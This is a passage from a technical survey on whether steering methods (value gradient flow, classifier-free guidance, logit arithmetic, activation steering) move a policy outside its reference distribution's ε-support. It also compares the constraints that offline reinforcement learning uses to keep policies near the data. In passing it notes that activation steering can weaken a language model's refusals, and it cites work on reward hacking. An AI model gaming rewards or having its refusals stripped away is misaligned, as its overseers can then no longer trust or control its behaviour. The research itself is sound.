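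### What can be proved instead

If both distributions really are one-dimensional Gaussians, there is no need to follow individual samples. One can compare the two intervals directly. As long as the policy's density reaches ε somewhere, the policy leaves exactly when

|m₁ − m₀| + s₁ √(2 log(1/(√(2π) s₁ ε))) > s₀ √(2 log(1/(√(2π) s₀ ε))),

or when the reference's own density never reaches ε. If steering shifts the Gaussian without changing its width, this holds whenever the means differ. The theorem is therefore true for pure shifts, at every threshold that the density reaches. More generally, any map that preserves volumes gives a policy whose ε-support has the same volume as the reference's. Such a policy can stay inside only if the two sets are essentially identical, as when T rotates a round Gaussian about its centre.

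For other references and maps, small steps have a useful local condition. One step multiplies the density at a fixed point x by approximately 1 − ηA(x), where

A(x) = φ(x) · ∇log μ(x) + ∇·φ(x).

Here φ(x) · ∇log μ(x) is positive if samples move towards denser parts of the reference and negative if they move towards sparser ones. When it is negative, the samples arriving at x come from a denser region and raise the density there. The term ∇·φ(x) accounts for spreading, which lowers the density. Liu and Wang use the same expression, the trace of what they call the Stein operator, with the target in place of the reference.

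At the boundary of the reference's ε-support, the density is exactly ε. If A is negative at any boundary point, a small enough step raises the density there above ε, and the policy leaves the support. If A is positive at every boundary point, the policy stays inside the support for a small enough step, at least for well-behaved references such as Gaussians. For N(0, 1), A(x) is φ′(x) − xφ(x). At x = 2.04, this is −2.04 for the shift and 3.15 for the contraction, which agrees with the two worked cases.

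A version of the theorem also holds for some unspecified ε. By Stein's identity, the average of A over the reference is zero, provided that φ doesn't grow too fast. Unless A is zero everywhere, it must therefore be negative at some point x, and small steps leave the ε-support at thresholds close to μ(x). The comparison lemma already guaranteed that some such threshold exists, but the sign of A also helps locate it. In the contraction example, A(x) = x² − 1 is negative only between −1 and 1, where the reference's density is above 0.242, so small steps in this direction leave only at thresholds above 0.242.

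A policy steered by a learned value function probably often leaves the reference's ε-support, because it leaves if the value function fails to hold samples in at even one point on the boundary. When an action has many coordinates, the boundary extends in many directions, and nothing in particular makes an extrapolating network hold samples in along all of it. A value function that falls steeply away from the data would do so.

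### Gradient, step size, steps and repulsion

Whether a steered policy leaves the ε-support depends on both the gradient's direction at the boundary and how much the step crowds samples together. Let the value be −(a − p)²/2, which peaks at p, and again use one sample, with ε = 0.05. If p is 1.8, the gradient at the boundary point 2.04 points inward. A small step still takes the policy outside the ε-support, because samples move closer together as they approach the peak, and this raises the density at the boundary by more than the inward movement lowers it. Small steps take the policy outside the ε-support for any p above 1.55.

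A larger step can keep the policy inside the reference's ε-support when a smaller one would take it outside. With p = 1.6, a single step with η = 0.1 puts the upper end of the policy's ε-support at 2.040, just past the reference's 2.038, while a single step with η = 0.5 puts it at 1.98. A single step with η = 0.5 takes the policy outside only if p is above 1.72.

More steps can also bring the policy back inside the reference's ε-support. With p = 2 and η = 0.5, the policy is outside after each of the first five steps and inside from the sixth onwards, because the samples concentrate more and more tightly around a peak that lies within the ε-support. If the peak were at 3, the policy would leave the ε-support and stay outside it.

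Repulsion can push samples out of the reference's ε-support even when the value peaks at the centre of the data. If R(a) = −a²/2, the policy approaches the target N(0, α) when there are many samples and the steps are small. For α = 0.25, this is the same distribution as after the contraction, and it stays inside the reference's ε-support. For α = 4, the target is N(0, 2²), whose ε-support, [−3.33, 3.33], extends beyond the reference's.

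### How much probability ends up outside

The share of outputs outside the reference's ε-support is more informative than whether the policy leaves it as a set. This share equals the reference's probability of drawing a starting point a with μ(T(a)) < ε. The condition has no determinant because each sample counts once wherever it lands. A developer with a density model of the reference can estimate the share by steering many reference samples and computing the fraction that land where the reference density is below ε.

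For N(0, 1) and ε = 0.05, 4.2 per cent of the probability lies outside the ε-support before any steering. The table shows the share outside after steering, with one sample and no repulsion unless noted.

| Value function and steps | Steered policy | Its 0.05-support | Leaves? | Share outside [−2.04, 2.04] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, one step of 0.1 | N(0.1, 1) | [−1.94, 2.14] | Yes | 4.3% |
| a, one step of 0.5 | N(0.5, 1) | [−1.54, 2.54] | Yes | 6.8% |
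| −a²/2, one step of 0.5 | N(0, 0.5²) | [−1.18, 1.18] | No | 0.005% |
| −(a − 2)²/2, one step of 0.5 | N(1, 0.5²) | [−0.18, 2.18] | Yes | 1.9% |
| −a²/2, repulsion with α = 4, limit | N(0, 2²) | [−3.33, 3.33] | Yes | 31% |
| a²/2, six steps of 0.5 | N(0, 11.4²) | Empty | No | 86% |

With the peak at 2, the policy leaves the reference's ε-support, but its outputs fall outside that set less than half as often as the reference's own outputs do. The value function a²/2 rises without limit in both directions, as a network's estimates might when it extrapolates badly. After six steps with this function, the policy's 0.05-support is empty, like that of the wide Gaussian N(0, 10²) discussed earlier. The policy therefore formally stays inside the reference's ε-support, although 86 per cent of its outputs are outside.

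For small steps, the share of samples outside the ε-support depends on how samples move across its boundary. In one dimension, the share changes at a rate of ε times the sum of the outward speeds at the two ends. Under a shift to the right, samples leave at the right end and enter at the left end at equal speeds, so the effects cancel at first. A shift of 0.1 is therefore enough for the policy to leave the ε-support but hardly changes the share outside it.

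The training settings of Xu and colleagues range from one step of 0.05 to five steps of 0.2 on most of the AntMaze tasks. If the reference were N(0, 1) and the value function had a slope of 1 everywhere, these settings would shift the policy by 0.05 and 1, putting 4.2 per cent and 15 per cent of its probability outside the reference's ε-support, respectively.

Theorem 1 in the same paper limits how far the policy can move, but the limit is too loose to help here. It concerns the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance based on the average kernel similarity of samples within and between two distributions. If the slope of the value function never exceeds c, the theorem gives

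MMD² ≤ (2ηL / σ√e) · (c/α + 1/(σ√e)).

With c, α and σ all equal to 1, the bound on MMD² for a single step of 0.5 is 0.97, whereas the true value for the shift from N(0, 1) to N(0.5, 1) is 0.047. For five steps of 0.2, the bound is 1.95, and MMD² with this kernel cannot exceed 2.

A small shift puts much more probability outside the ε-support when an action has many coordinates. Suppose an action has 100 coordinates, each following N(0, 1), and ε is chosen so that the reference's ε-support holds 95 per cent of the probability. If steering shifts every coordinate by 0.5, the share outside rises from 5 per cent to about 50 per cent. In one dimension, the same shift added less than three percentage points. The contraction to a/2 still stays inside in 100 dimensions, but it moves typical samples from a distance of about 10 from the centre to about 5. This is the interior region described earlier,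 where the reference has high density but almost no samples.

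## Do diffusion guidance, logit arithmetic and activation steering also leave the reference distribution?

Value Gradient Flow moves finished samples, whereas three more widely used kinds of steering act during generation. Diffusion guidance changes each denoising step, logit arithmetic changes the next-token probabilities, and activation steering changes the network's internal activations. All three can take a model well outside its reference's ε-support, but only logit arithmetic does so purely by reweighting.

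### Diffusion guidance

To train a diffusion model, developers add noise to data points and teach a network to remove it. A noisy sample has the form

x_t = √(1 − σ²) · x₀ + σξ,

where x₀ is a clean data point, ξ is standard Gaussian noise and the noise level σ lies between 0 and 1. Let μ_t be the distribution of noisy samples at that level. The network's predictions amount to an estimate of the gradient ∇log μ_t. To generate, the model starts from pure noise and follows this gradient in small steps while σ falls to zero.

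Guidance adds another gradient at every step. Suppose that we want samples from the tilted distribution μ(x₀) exp(R(x₀)/β)/Z. The correct gradient at a noisy point x is

∇log μ_t(x) + ∇log E[exp(R(x₀)/β) | x_t = x],

where the expectation runs over the clean points that could lie behind x. With this gradient, guidance would only reweight the reference, and the earlier bounds on tilting would apply. But computing the expectation at every step is expensive, so most methods use a cheaper substitute, such as the gradient of R at the noisy point itself.

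Classifier-free guidance, the standard method for image generators, steers towards a label or prompt c. Its intended target is μ(x) p(c|x)ʷ, where the weight w sets the strength. One network learns to denoise both with and without c, and the sampler combines its two predictions as

without c + w · (with c − without c).

When w is 1, this is the ordinary conditional model. For larger w, guidance adds the gradient of w log E[p(c|x₀) | x_t = x], but the correct term is the gradient of log E[p(c|x₀)ʷ | x_t = x]. The two differ because guidance takes the power after averaging instead of before.

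*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with two classes that don't overlap. The probability p(c|x₀) is 1 inside the class and 0 outside it. Raising it to the power w changes nothing, so the correct target is the class's own distribution for every w. Guidance still pushes samples w times as hard, and they crowd towards the edge of the class farthest from the other class.

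In another example from Chidambaram and colleagues, the classes follow N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1). If we solve the guided equation numerically for the positive class with w = 10, half of the samples end up above about 3.6, where the exact target puts only about 1 per cent of its probability. The class's density at 3.6 is 0.014, so with ε = 0.05 most guided samples are outside its ε-support. They prove that for large w almost all samples lie at a distance of order √w or more.

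With perfect networks, samples from the non-overlapping classes end up inside the data's exact support, though close to its edge. Partway through denoising, however, they move past the edge and then return. Training included few noisy samples in that region, so large errors there barely raise the network's average error. Chidambaram and colleagues construct distributions for which a large enough guidance weight w leaves almost every sample outside the support, however small the average error is. They suggest using the largest w for which the path doesn't move out and back.

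*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for a case where the conditional distribution has several clusters and the unconditional one is a single Gaussian. In its one-dimensional example, the clusters are at −3 and 3, and a guidance weight of 3 moves them to about −9 and 9. Exact tilting would put them in the same places, so their new positions are not evidence of transport. They move this far under exact tilting because the implied value, log [p(x|c)/p(x)], rises without limit away from the centre, as R(x) = x did in the earlier Gaussian example. Guidance differs from exact tilting here by skewing the shape of the clusters towards the sample that the model produces from zero noise.

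Their tests on image models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX-Klein-9B, agree with the formula in direction. Stronger guidance pushed samples further along the line from the unconditional average to their cluster, but had no net effect along random directions. For prompts whose images split about evenly between two types, such as a subject facing left or right, stronger guidance increased the share of one type, but some variety remained even at high guidance weights.

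*Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* (2025) proves that guidance produces more high-quality samples for a broad class of distributions, with quality measured by a classifier's probabilities. A sample can score well on this measure and still lie far from most of the data. In the two-Gaussian example, a perfect classifier assigns a sample at 3.6 to the right class with a probability above 99.9 per cent, although the class rarely produces such values.

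Guided samples can also stay within the support of the data but fail to follow the tilted distribution. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that, in models that generate by filling in masked tokens, guided samples deviate from the tilted distribution at every positive guidance strength. In one worked example with very strong guidance, the sampler multiplies the class's original probabilities by 2, 1 or 0 before rescaling, so it produces only outputs that the class already contains, but not in the proportions the tilted distribution requires.

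Exact guidance is possible in some settings. Jiang, Wang and colleagues, in *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy*, derive the correct extra term for a family of robot policies by working out how the expectation changes during generation. McDonald and Bartlett (2026), in *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, treat data whose coordinates are all −1 or 1. For a value of the form b · x₀, the tilted model's prediction at x equals the base model's prediction at a different input. In the notation above, that input is

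x + σ²b / √(1 − σ²).

If b is 1 in every coordinate and σ² is 0.99, the shift is 9.9 per coordinate, while ordinary noisy coordinates have a standard deviation of 1. The output distribution is only a reweighting, but to produce it the network must predict accurately at inputs that ordinary training never supplies. McDonald and Bartlett therefore rescale the data at random during training so that the network learns to handle such inputs.

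### Guidance in robot policies

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) applies classifier-free guidance to offline reinforcement learning. Frans and colleagues label a recorded action as good if its estimated value is at least the state's average, then train a flow model with and without the label. The ideal policy is the behaviour policy restricted to good actions. As with the non-overlapping classes, the label's probability is 0 or 1, so this policy is the same for every positive w. Frans and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that changing w still changed performance. Any gain from a larger w must therefore come from guidance's departure from exact reweighting, or from network errors that the larger w happens to offset.

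They tried five weights from 1 to 3 for each task. On a simulated task called square, their method succeeded 50 per cent of the time with one set of demonstrations, against 16 per cent for weighted cloning with a diffusion policy. On one ant maze, their method succeeded 19 per cent of the time, against 38 per cent for FQL.

Another version needs no value function and instead uses a goal the robot later reached as its label. Its target, μ(a|s) p(goal|s, a)ʷ, does depend on w. Raising w from 1 to 3 increased success from 4 to 30 per cent in a giant point maze and from 13 to 37 per cent on a one-cube task with camera images. It made little difference on the puzzles, where success stayed near zero.

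Stronger guidance can also make a robot's movements violate physical constraints. In *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) let users steer a trained policy by pointing, sketching a path or nudging the robot. In a maze, steering towards a sketched path made the planned movement match the sketch more closely but caused more collisions.

Wang and colleagues explain that adding the two gradients approximates sampling from the sum of the policy's distribution and the user's objective, instead of their product. If the objective is strong, the sum can be large even where the policy's low probability would make the product small. They reduced the problem by repeating each denoising step several times at the same noise level, which gives the policy's gradient more chances to pull the sample back. This produced the best compromise among the six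 methods they compared.

Du and Song (2025) found a similar limit in *DynaGuide* when they guided a policy with a model that predicts an action's outcome. Success on a switch task rose with guidance strength, then fell as the movements became unstable. They attribute such failures to the added gradient, which pulls the policy's noise predictions out of distribution, and errors then compound over the remaining steps. Like Wang and colleagues, they repeated each step, four times in most experiments.

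Their results also show that guidance can do better than selection. After they removed 99 per cent of the switch-on demonstrations from the policy's training data, guidance still produced that behaviour 40 per cent of the time. Picking the best of five samples did worse, as expected, because this can raise an action's probability at most fivefold at each decision. On a real robot, a policy trained only to arrange cups touched a computer mouse twice as often with guidance. Reweighting could also double the rate, so this result does not establish that the policy gained a movement it could not make before.

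In *VG-Steer* (2026), guidance with a fixed step and no further safeguards succeeded on 23.8 per cent of attempts at tasks altered from the training conditions, slightly below the 26.3 per cent achieved without steering. Even the paper's more careful method could spoil correct movements on tasks where the base policy usually succeeded.

### Logit arithmetic

Logits are the scores that a language model computes for each token before the softmax. Logit arithmetic adds or subtracts the logits of two models, or of one model with two different prompts. Subtracting logits is the same as dividing probabilities, apart from rescaling. If p₁ is a token's probability under a large model and p₂ its probability under a small one, the ratio p₁/p₂ is high for tokens to which the large model gives a much higher probability than the small one does. People who use this method hope that these tokens reflect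 what the large model has learned and the small one has not.

The ratio takes no account of whether either model considers the token likely.

| Token | p₁ | p₂ | p₁/p₂ | p₁ · (p₁/p₂) | p₁ · (p₁/p₂)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Rare | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |

By the ratio alone, the rare token ranks ahead by a factor of 500, although the large model would choose it only once in 100,000 draws. Its advantage also depends on the small model's estimate of its probability, 10⁻⁸, which training barely constrains because a token that almost never occurs contributes almost nothing to the average loss. An estimate of 10⁻⁶ would have given a ratio of 10. This is another case of extrapolation error, with the log ratio serving as the value function.

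The rules in the last two columns keep p₁ as a factor, so they tilt the large model's distribution. When the exponent on the ratio is 1, the common token is still much more probable than the rare one, but the rare token becomes more probable once the exponent exceeds about 1.8. If p₂ is the same model without the prompt, this rule is classifier-free guidance applied to tokens, with w equal to the exponent plus one.

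The tilt is exact for a single token, where it only reweights, but not for a whole response, because the rule rescales the probabilities after every token. Suppose both models start with A or B equally often. After A, both give two continuations 0.5 each. After B, the large model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, while the small one gives 0.5 each. With one power of the ratio, tilting whole responses would raise B's share to 62 per cent, because the models differ only after B. Tilting token by token leaves it at 50 per cent, because the first step uses only the first token's probabilities, which are the same in both models. Even so, the large model could produce every response that results. A very rare token matters mostly because both models must then continue from text unlike their training data.

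Contrastive decoding, which Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues proposed in 2022, scores tokens by the ratio but excludes any token that the large model gives less than a tenth of the probability of its most likely token. In the table, if 0.6 is the highest probability, the cutoff is 0.06 and the rare token is excluded. This is a support constraint on each token, but because the threshold is relative to the highest probability, it can never exclude every token, as a fixed ε can. It permits at most 7 tokens when the highest probability is 0.6 and up to 991 when it is 0.01.

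The cutoff also protects tokens to which both models assign a probability close to 1, such as the last part of a familiar word. The ratio of the two probabilities is also close to 1, so without the cutoff almost any other token could score higher. But if the large model's top token has a probability above 91 per cent, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so the cutoff removes all the others and the contrast has no effect.

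Later methods use the same kind of cutoff. DoLa (2023) contrasts a model's final layer with an earlier one and keeps the relative threshold. Min-p sampling (2024) applies the threshold to ordinary sampling from a single model, and is available in inference programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp. Top-p sampling would also normally exclude the rare token if it filtered the large model's probabilities before the contrast. After a contrast without a cutoff, the rare token could be the most likely one, and top-p would then keep it. The threshold therefore has to use the reference's probabilities, not the steered distribution's.

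### Activation steering

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. The intermediate result between layers is called a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers. To build a steering vector, researchers run the model on examples that show some behaviour and on matching examples that don't, then take the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. While the model generates text, they add a multiple of this vector to the hidden states at a chosen layer. The later layers compute the next token's probabilities from the altered states.

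Activation steering keeps the exact support of the model's outputs, because the softmax still gives every token a positive probability. But it transports the hidden states. At the layer where the vector is added, steering shifts their whole distribution, and such a shift always moves part of the density outside its original ε-support, for any ε that the density reaches.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a related result about exact support. A model with a limited context length can receive only finitely many prompts, so without steering it can produce only finitely many hidden states at a given layer and position. The paper shows that a steered state almost surely matches none of them, where the probability is over the model's random initial weights. Even if someone chooses a steering vector to force a match at one token, the states almost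 surely diverge at the next.

The theorem concerns only exact matches, so a shift of a billionth would satisfy it without changing what the model writes. Similarly, a sample in the discrete part of the proof by Xu and colleagues could miss every listed point and still lie among them. Distances between states are more informative. On three models with between 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters, Mishra and colleagues searched the vocabulary for tokens that would reproduce a given sequence of hidden states. The search recovered the prompt from unsteered states but failed at the first token for every steered sequence, and the closest candidates were far away. The nearest ordinary states usually belonged to the original prompt, so steering had not moved the model towards the state another prompt would produce. Steering can weaken a model's refusals, but this does not show that any prompt could do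 the same.

The direction of the shift matters as well as its size. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studied model answers to questions such as "What day comes four days after Monday?" The hidden states for related answers lie near a curved surface. If the seven days lay on a circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would cut across the inside, where ordinary questions produce no states. Steering along a surface fitted to the states gave smooth transitions between neighbouring answers, while steering in straight lines produced output probabilities far from those of the unsteered model.

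*Why Steering Works* (2026) builds a model of capability loss on this idea, but it assumes rather than derives that larger shifts make the hidden states less usable. A related proposal, capping, changes a hidden state only when it passes a limit along the chosen direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) argues that capping should, in principle, disturb the model less than adding the same vector everywhere.

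*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of the side effects. Raj steered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination. For each of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, Raj chose the steering strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping accuracy losses on three standard benchmarks within a limit, then tested that setting on new questions.

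| Permitted loss of accuracy | Combinations with any steering | Still effective and within the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

The figure for a one-point limit may be low partly because the test was strict, since a setting passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval met the limit. The effect on behaviour was more reliable. It was almost as large on new examples as on those used to choose the settings, and random vectors that disturbed unrelated prompts just as much had almost no effect on the target behaviour.

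Settings that met the three-point limit still made the model worse on other tests. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10 points on average, though with only 64 questions the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6 per cent on average, and larger vectors generally raised it more. Over 200 tokens, a 6.6 per cent rise makes ordinary text nearly 400,000 times less probable under the steered model than under the original.

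Steered models showed other faults in free-form writing, where a language model scored responses for each behaviour from 0 to 4. Sycophancy moved as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 in one direction and 2.77 in the other. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 in both directions, which looks more like general damage than control. In 12 of 288 sets of responses, all involving Llama 3.1, at least one response was still running after 4,096 tokens.

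Whether a steered model leaves the reference's ε-support depends on the probability that the unsteered model assigns to the steered model's text. A developer can measure this by running the unsteered model over the steered model's responses, which takes little compute. Perplexity on Wikipedia instead measures how improbable ordinary text has become for the steered model.

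## Which constraints keep a policy inside the support?

A constraint should prevent a steered policy from leaving the ε-support, because running the reference model over the policy's outputs can reveal a departure only after training. Limiting the distance between the policy's distribution and the reference model's does not prevent it, since each of the common distances allows some outputs far outside the ε-support. Thresholds on the density of individual actions can work if the density estimate is accurate. Restricting the noise that a generator starts from gives an exact guarantee, but only that the policy stays within what the generator can produce, which may include actions absent from the data.

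### Limits on distance

A finite KL divergence guarantees containment of the exact support, as Zhang and colleagues prove, but containment does not keep the divergence small.

For rare actions the guarantee is much weaker. Take any set of outputs, and let p be its probability under π and q its probability under μ. Then

KL(π‖μ) ≥ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)],

with equality if π keeps the reference's proportions both inside the set and outside it. For p = 0.01 and q = 10⁻⁹, the right-hand side is 0.15. A limit of about 0.15 nats therefore lets a policy spend 1 per cent of its outputs on events that the reference produces once in a billion. Always choosing A, the most common action in the table of recorded actions, has a divergence of 0.51, more than three times as much. With a limit of 10 nats, a policy could spend half its outputs on one-in-a-billion events.

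Training usually limits the average divergence over states, which allows a larger divergence in some states than a limit on each state would. A policy could match the reference in 99 per cent of states and, in the rest, always choose an action that the reference takes one time in a million. Its divergence would be 13.8 nats in those states but only 0.14 nats on average.

A KL limit also caps improvement. According to a lemma by Mao and colleagues, if rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the policy's expected return can exceed the behaviour policy's by at most

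√2 · R_max · √KL / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, no return can exceed 100, but the lemma's cap is above 100 once the divergence passes 0.00005. The lemma is therefore poor evidence that practical KL limits are too strict. Examples with a rare good action, such as action C, are better evidence.

Limiting the Wasserstein distance W, the root-mean-square distance that probability has to travel, doesn't even keep a policy inside the exact support. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the reference's exact support leaves out some actions, then for every positive limit on W, some policy satisfies the limit but leaves the support. Their proof moves a little probability from just inside the support's edge to just outside it.

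A limit on W also permits larger moves. Moving a share δ of the probability by a distance d gives a W of at most d√δ. With a limit of 0.1 centimetres, a robot policy could move all its actions by 0.1 centimetres, 1 per cent of them by 1 centimetre, or 0.01 per cent by 10 centimetres. The proposition doesn't apply to a Gaussian reference, which covers every action, but even there a limit on W doesn't guarantee that the policy's ε-support stays inside the reference's. If the reference is N(0, 1) and the policy is the same distribution shifted by a small distance, W equals the shift, and the policy's 0.05-support extends past one end of the reference's by that distance. About 96 per cent of the policy's outputs still fall inside the reference's 0.05-support.

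FQL, the baseline that trains a one-step policy on the value gradient, uses a penalty of this kind. In *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies*, Im, Kolobov and colleagues define the penalty for a version that plans several actions at once as α times the squared distance between the policy's action and an imitation model's action from the same noise. If the value has a slope of c everywhere, the best policy under this penalty moves every action by c/(2α), including actions at the edge of the data. Multiplying the rewards by ten makes the move ten times longer, so α needs retuning for each task. Zhang and colleagues used tuned weights of 10 for an ant maze and 300 for three manipulation environments.

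Limiting the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is no better at keeping a policy inside the support. In the earlier example, Xu and colleagues' bound on the squared MMD for Value Gradient Flow was 1.95 out of a possible 2, and a tighter limit would still exclude some policies inside the support before others that leave it. Suppose the reference is N(0, 1) and the kernel width is 1. A policy that always returns 2, which is inside the 0.05-support, has a squared MMD of 1.06. A policy that imitates the reference but sends 10 per cent of its outputs to 100 has a squared MMD of only 0.016. With a kernel ten times wider, the first policy still has the larger value, 0.039 compared with 0.020.

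### Thresholds on density

Kumar and colleagues began with a direct constraint in 2019. Their method, BEAR, aims to find the best policy among those that never choose an action whose reference probability is below ε. Their main theorem bounds how far such learning can end up from the best possible return:

shortfall ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² · K · d + b/(1 − γ).

K measures how much more often the permitted policies could visit a state than the data do. The error d is the largest expected training error a permitted policy can have in a state, averaged over the data. The term b is the most value the constraint can remove in one step.

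Raising ε lowers K, because fewer policies remain, but it can raise b. In the table of recorded actions, raising ε from 5 to 20 per cent excludes C and leaves B as the best permitted action, which lowers the best value from 7 to 5. With γ = 0.9, b is then at least 1.8, and the second term is at least 18.

The theorem is a better guide to the direction of this trade-off than to its size. If γ is 0.99, ε is 0.05, a single policy produced the data, and the rarest state that permitted policies can reach makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, then Kumar and colleagues' bound on K is about 94,000 and the coefficient of d is nearly a billion.

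Since the behaviour policy is unknown, BEAR replaces the threshold with a limit of 0.05 on an MMD estimated from a few samples. Kumar and colleagues found that four or five samples worked slightly better than ten, and they argue that with so few samples the MMD compares supports more than densities. This is partly because an estimate of the squared MMD from n policy samples is, on average, too high by (1 − k̄)/n, plus a term that doesn't depend on the policy, where k̄ is the average kernel similarity between two of the policy's own outputs. A concentrated policy has a k̄ near 1 and avoids most of this excess, so a small n reduces the relative penalty on concentration. In the Gaussian example, however, the excess for a policy that imitates the reference is only 0.11 when n is 4, far too little to offset the 1.06 of the policy that always returns 2.

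In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, BEAR learned from random, mediocre and near-optimal data, while each of its main rivals failed on at least one of these. But *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) later found that BEAR constrained its policy only loosely and performed poorly.

Their own method, SPOT, estimates the reference density μ(a|s) with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each action into a few numbers and reconstructs it. It then trains a policy that returns one action per state to maximise

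Q(s, a) + λ log μ(a|s).

The theory behind SPOT requires log μ to exceed log ε in every state. Because a separate constraint for each state is impractical, SPOT constrains only the average over states. Suppose the reference is N(0, 1) in every state and ε is 0.05. A policy that chooses the mean in nine states out of ten can choose an action 6.4 standard deviations from the mean in the tenth and still satisfy the constraint.

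SPOT's penalty also favours common actions over rare ones inside the ε-support. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows the problem on a small grid, where the behaviour policy becomes less likely to take the right step as it nears the goal. A method with a KL penalty reproduced this decline. SPOT did well while the right step was common but failed once the wrong one had become much more likely.

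The paper's remedy, a fixed penalty outside the ε-support and none inside, has a different weakness. Let the reference be N(0, 1), let the value be R(a) = a, and let the actions range from −5 to 5. With a penalty of 4, the best action is 2.04, at the edge of the 0.05-support. With a penalty of 1, it is 5, because the extra value exceeds the penalty. The penalty doesn't grow with distance, so a large enough overestimate of value will always overcome it. Training also replaces the sudden jump with a steep, smooth curve that is nearly flat far outside the support, so a policy that has gone that far gets almost no signal to return.

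On nine locomotion datasets, the fixed penalty averaged 91 and SPOT averaged 86, but the fixed penalty also used a better density model, based on diffusion. In an ablation where both used the diffusion model, the fixed penalty still beat SPOT's penalty in every environment. With SPOT's density model, however, the fixed penalty often did badly. The diffusion model's denoising error is only a rough substitute for the log density, so the threshold in the code does not correspond to a known ε.

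### Learning from recorded actions and their neighbours

A method can avoid density thresholds by training only on recorded actions. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) does this when it estimates values, and *PIQL* (Han, Afifi and Marot, 2026) extends it with a support constraint whose threshold is zero. In each round, PIQL tilts its current policy, whereas IQL always tilts the behaviour policy, so PIQL's tilts compound. With the estimates in the table and β = 2, one tilt gives action C a probability of 27 per cent, and five tilts give it 97 per cent. Action D stays at zero because there is no record of it to reweight.

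This containment applies to the target that PIQL's policy network is trained to imitate, but the network itself outputs a Gaussian, which has positive density everywhere. If the target gives equal weight to movements of 4 and 5 centimetres, the fitted Gaussian will peak at 4.5 centimetres, a movement that is not in the data. PIQL also changes how IQL learns its value function, so PIQL's higher scores can't be attributed to the support constraint alone.

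The neighbourhood constraint of Mao and colleagues permits any action within a distance r of one recorded in the same state. With recorded actions at 4 and 5 centimetres and r = 0.3, the policy can choose from 3.7 to 4.3 and from 4.7 to 5.3, but not 4.5 or 7. The adaptive version multiplies r by exp(−κA), where A is the recorded action's advantage (its value minus the state's average) and κ sets how strongly the advantage affects the radius. If κ is 1 and the advantages are −0.5 and 0.5, the radii become 0.49 and 0.18, so the policy can search farther from the worse action than from the better one.

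Mao and colleagues prove that, with enough records, the neighbourhoods approximate the exact support if it is bounded. The number of records required grows quickly with the number of coordinates. With r = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula requires about 106 records of the state if the actions are spread evenly over an interval of length 1, and more than 300 million if they are spread evenly over a five-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. In robotics, a state described by real numbers rarely occurs twice, so the permitted set is often just a ball around one action.

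The neighbourhoods also differ from the ε-support. One recorded action is enough to permit the actions around it, even if it was an accident and its density is below ε, and the adaptive rule gives a bad action a larger neighbourhood. Another result limits how much the network's estimate can change between a recorded action and its neighbour, but it doesn't limit the estimate's error. If the recorded action moves a robot to the edge of a table, a smooth estimate may not reflect that a slightly larger movement would make the robot fall.

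The table gives average scores on D4RL, where 100 is expert level.

| Method | What restrains the policy | Nine locomotion datasets | Six AntMaze datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR | Sampled MMD | 34 | 24* |
| IQL | Recorded actions only | 77 | 65 |
| SPOT | Log-density penalty | 86 | 60 |
| Only-support constraint | Fixed penalty below a threshold | 91 | 62 |
| PIQL | Repeated reweighting of recorded actions | 82 | 83* |
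| Adaptive neighbourhoods | Distance from recorded actions | 90 | 74 |

The starred scores come from an older version of the AntMaze data and are not comparable with the others in that column. The table can't be used to rank the constraints themselves, because the methods also differ in how they learn values and represent policies. Tuning also affects the scores. Wu and colleagues chose SPOT's penalty weight from fewer than ten values by testing policies in the environment, and they acknowledge that extensive testing of this kind is impractical in real applications.

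### Steering a generator's noise

Like DSRL, ReFORM (the method of Zhang and colleagues) steers a generator's starting noise, so it can return only actions that the generator could already produce.

1. Train a flow model to imitate the recorded actions, starting from noise spread uniformly over a ball. For actions with d coordinates between −1 and 1, the ball's radius is √d.
2. Train a one-step network to reproduce the flow model's output, so that gradients need not pass through all ten of its steps.
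3. Train a second flow model, the noise generator, which moves uniform noise to places in the ball that the imitation model turns into high-value actions.
4. Whenever a step of the noise generator would end outside the ball, remove the outward part of the step.
5. To act, draw uniform noise, pass it through the noise generator, and give the result to the imitation model.

The correction in step 4 keeps the point in the ball. Let z be the current point, ẑ the point after a step that leaves the ball, and n the unit vector from the centre towards ẑ. The corrected point is (z · n)n. It is no farther from the centre than z, so it is still in the ball. For example, in a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, if a step goes from (0.9, 0) to (1.2, 0.4), the correction moves the point to (0.81, 0.27).

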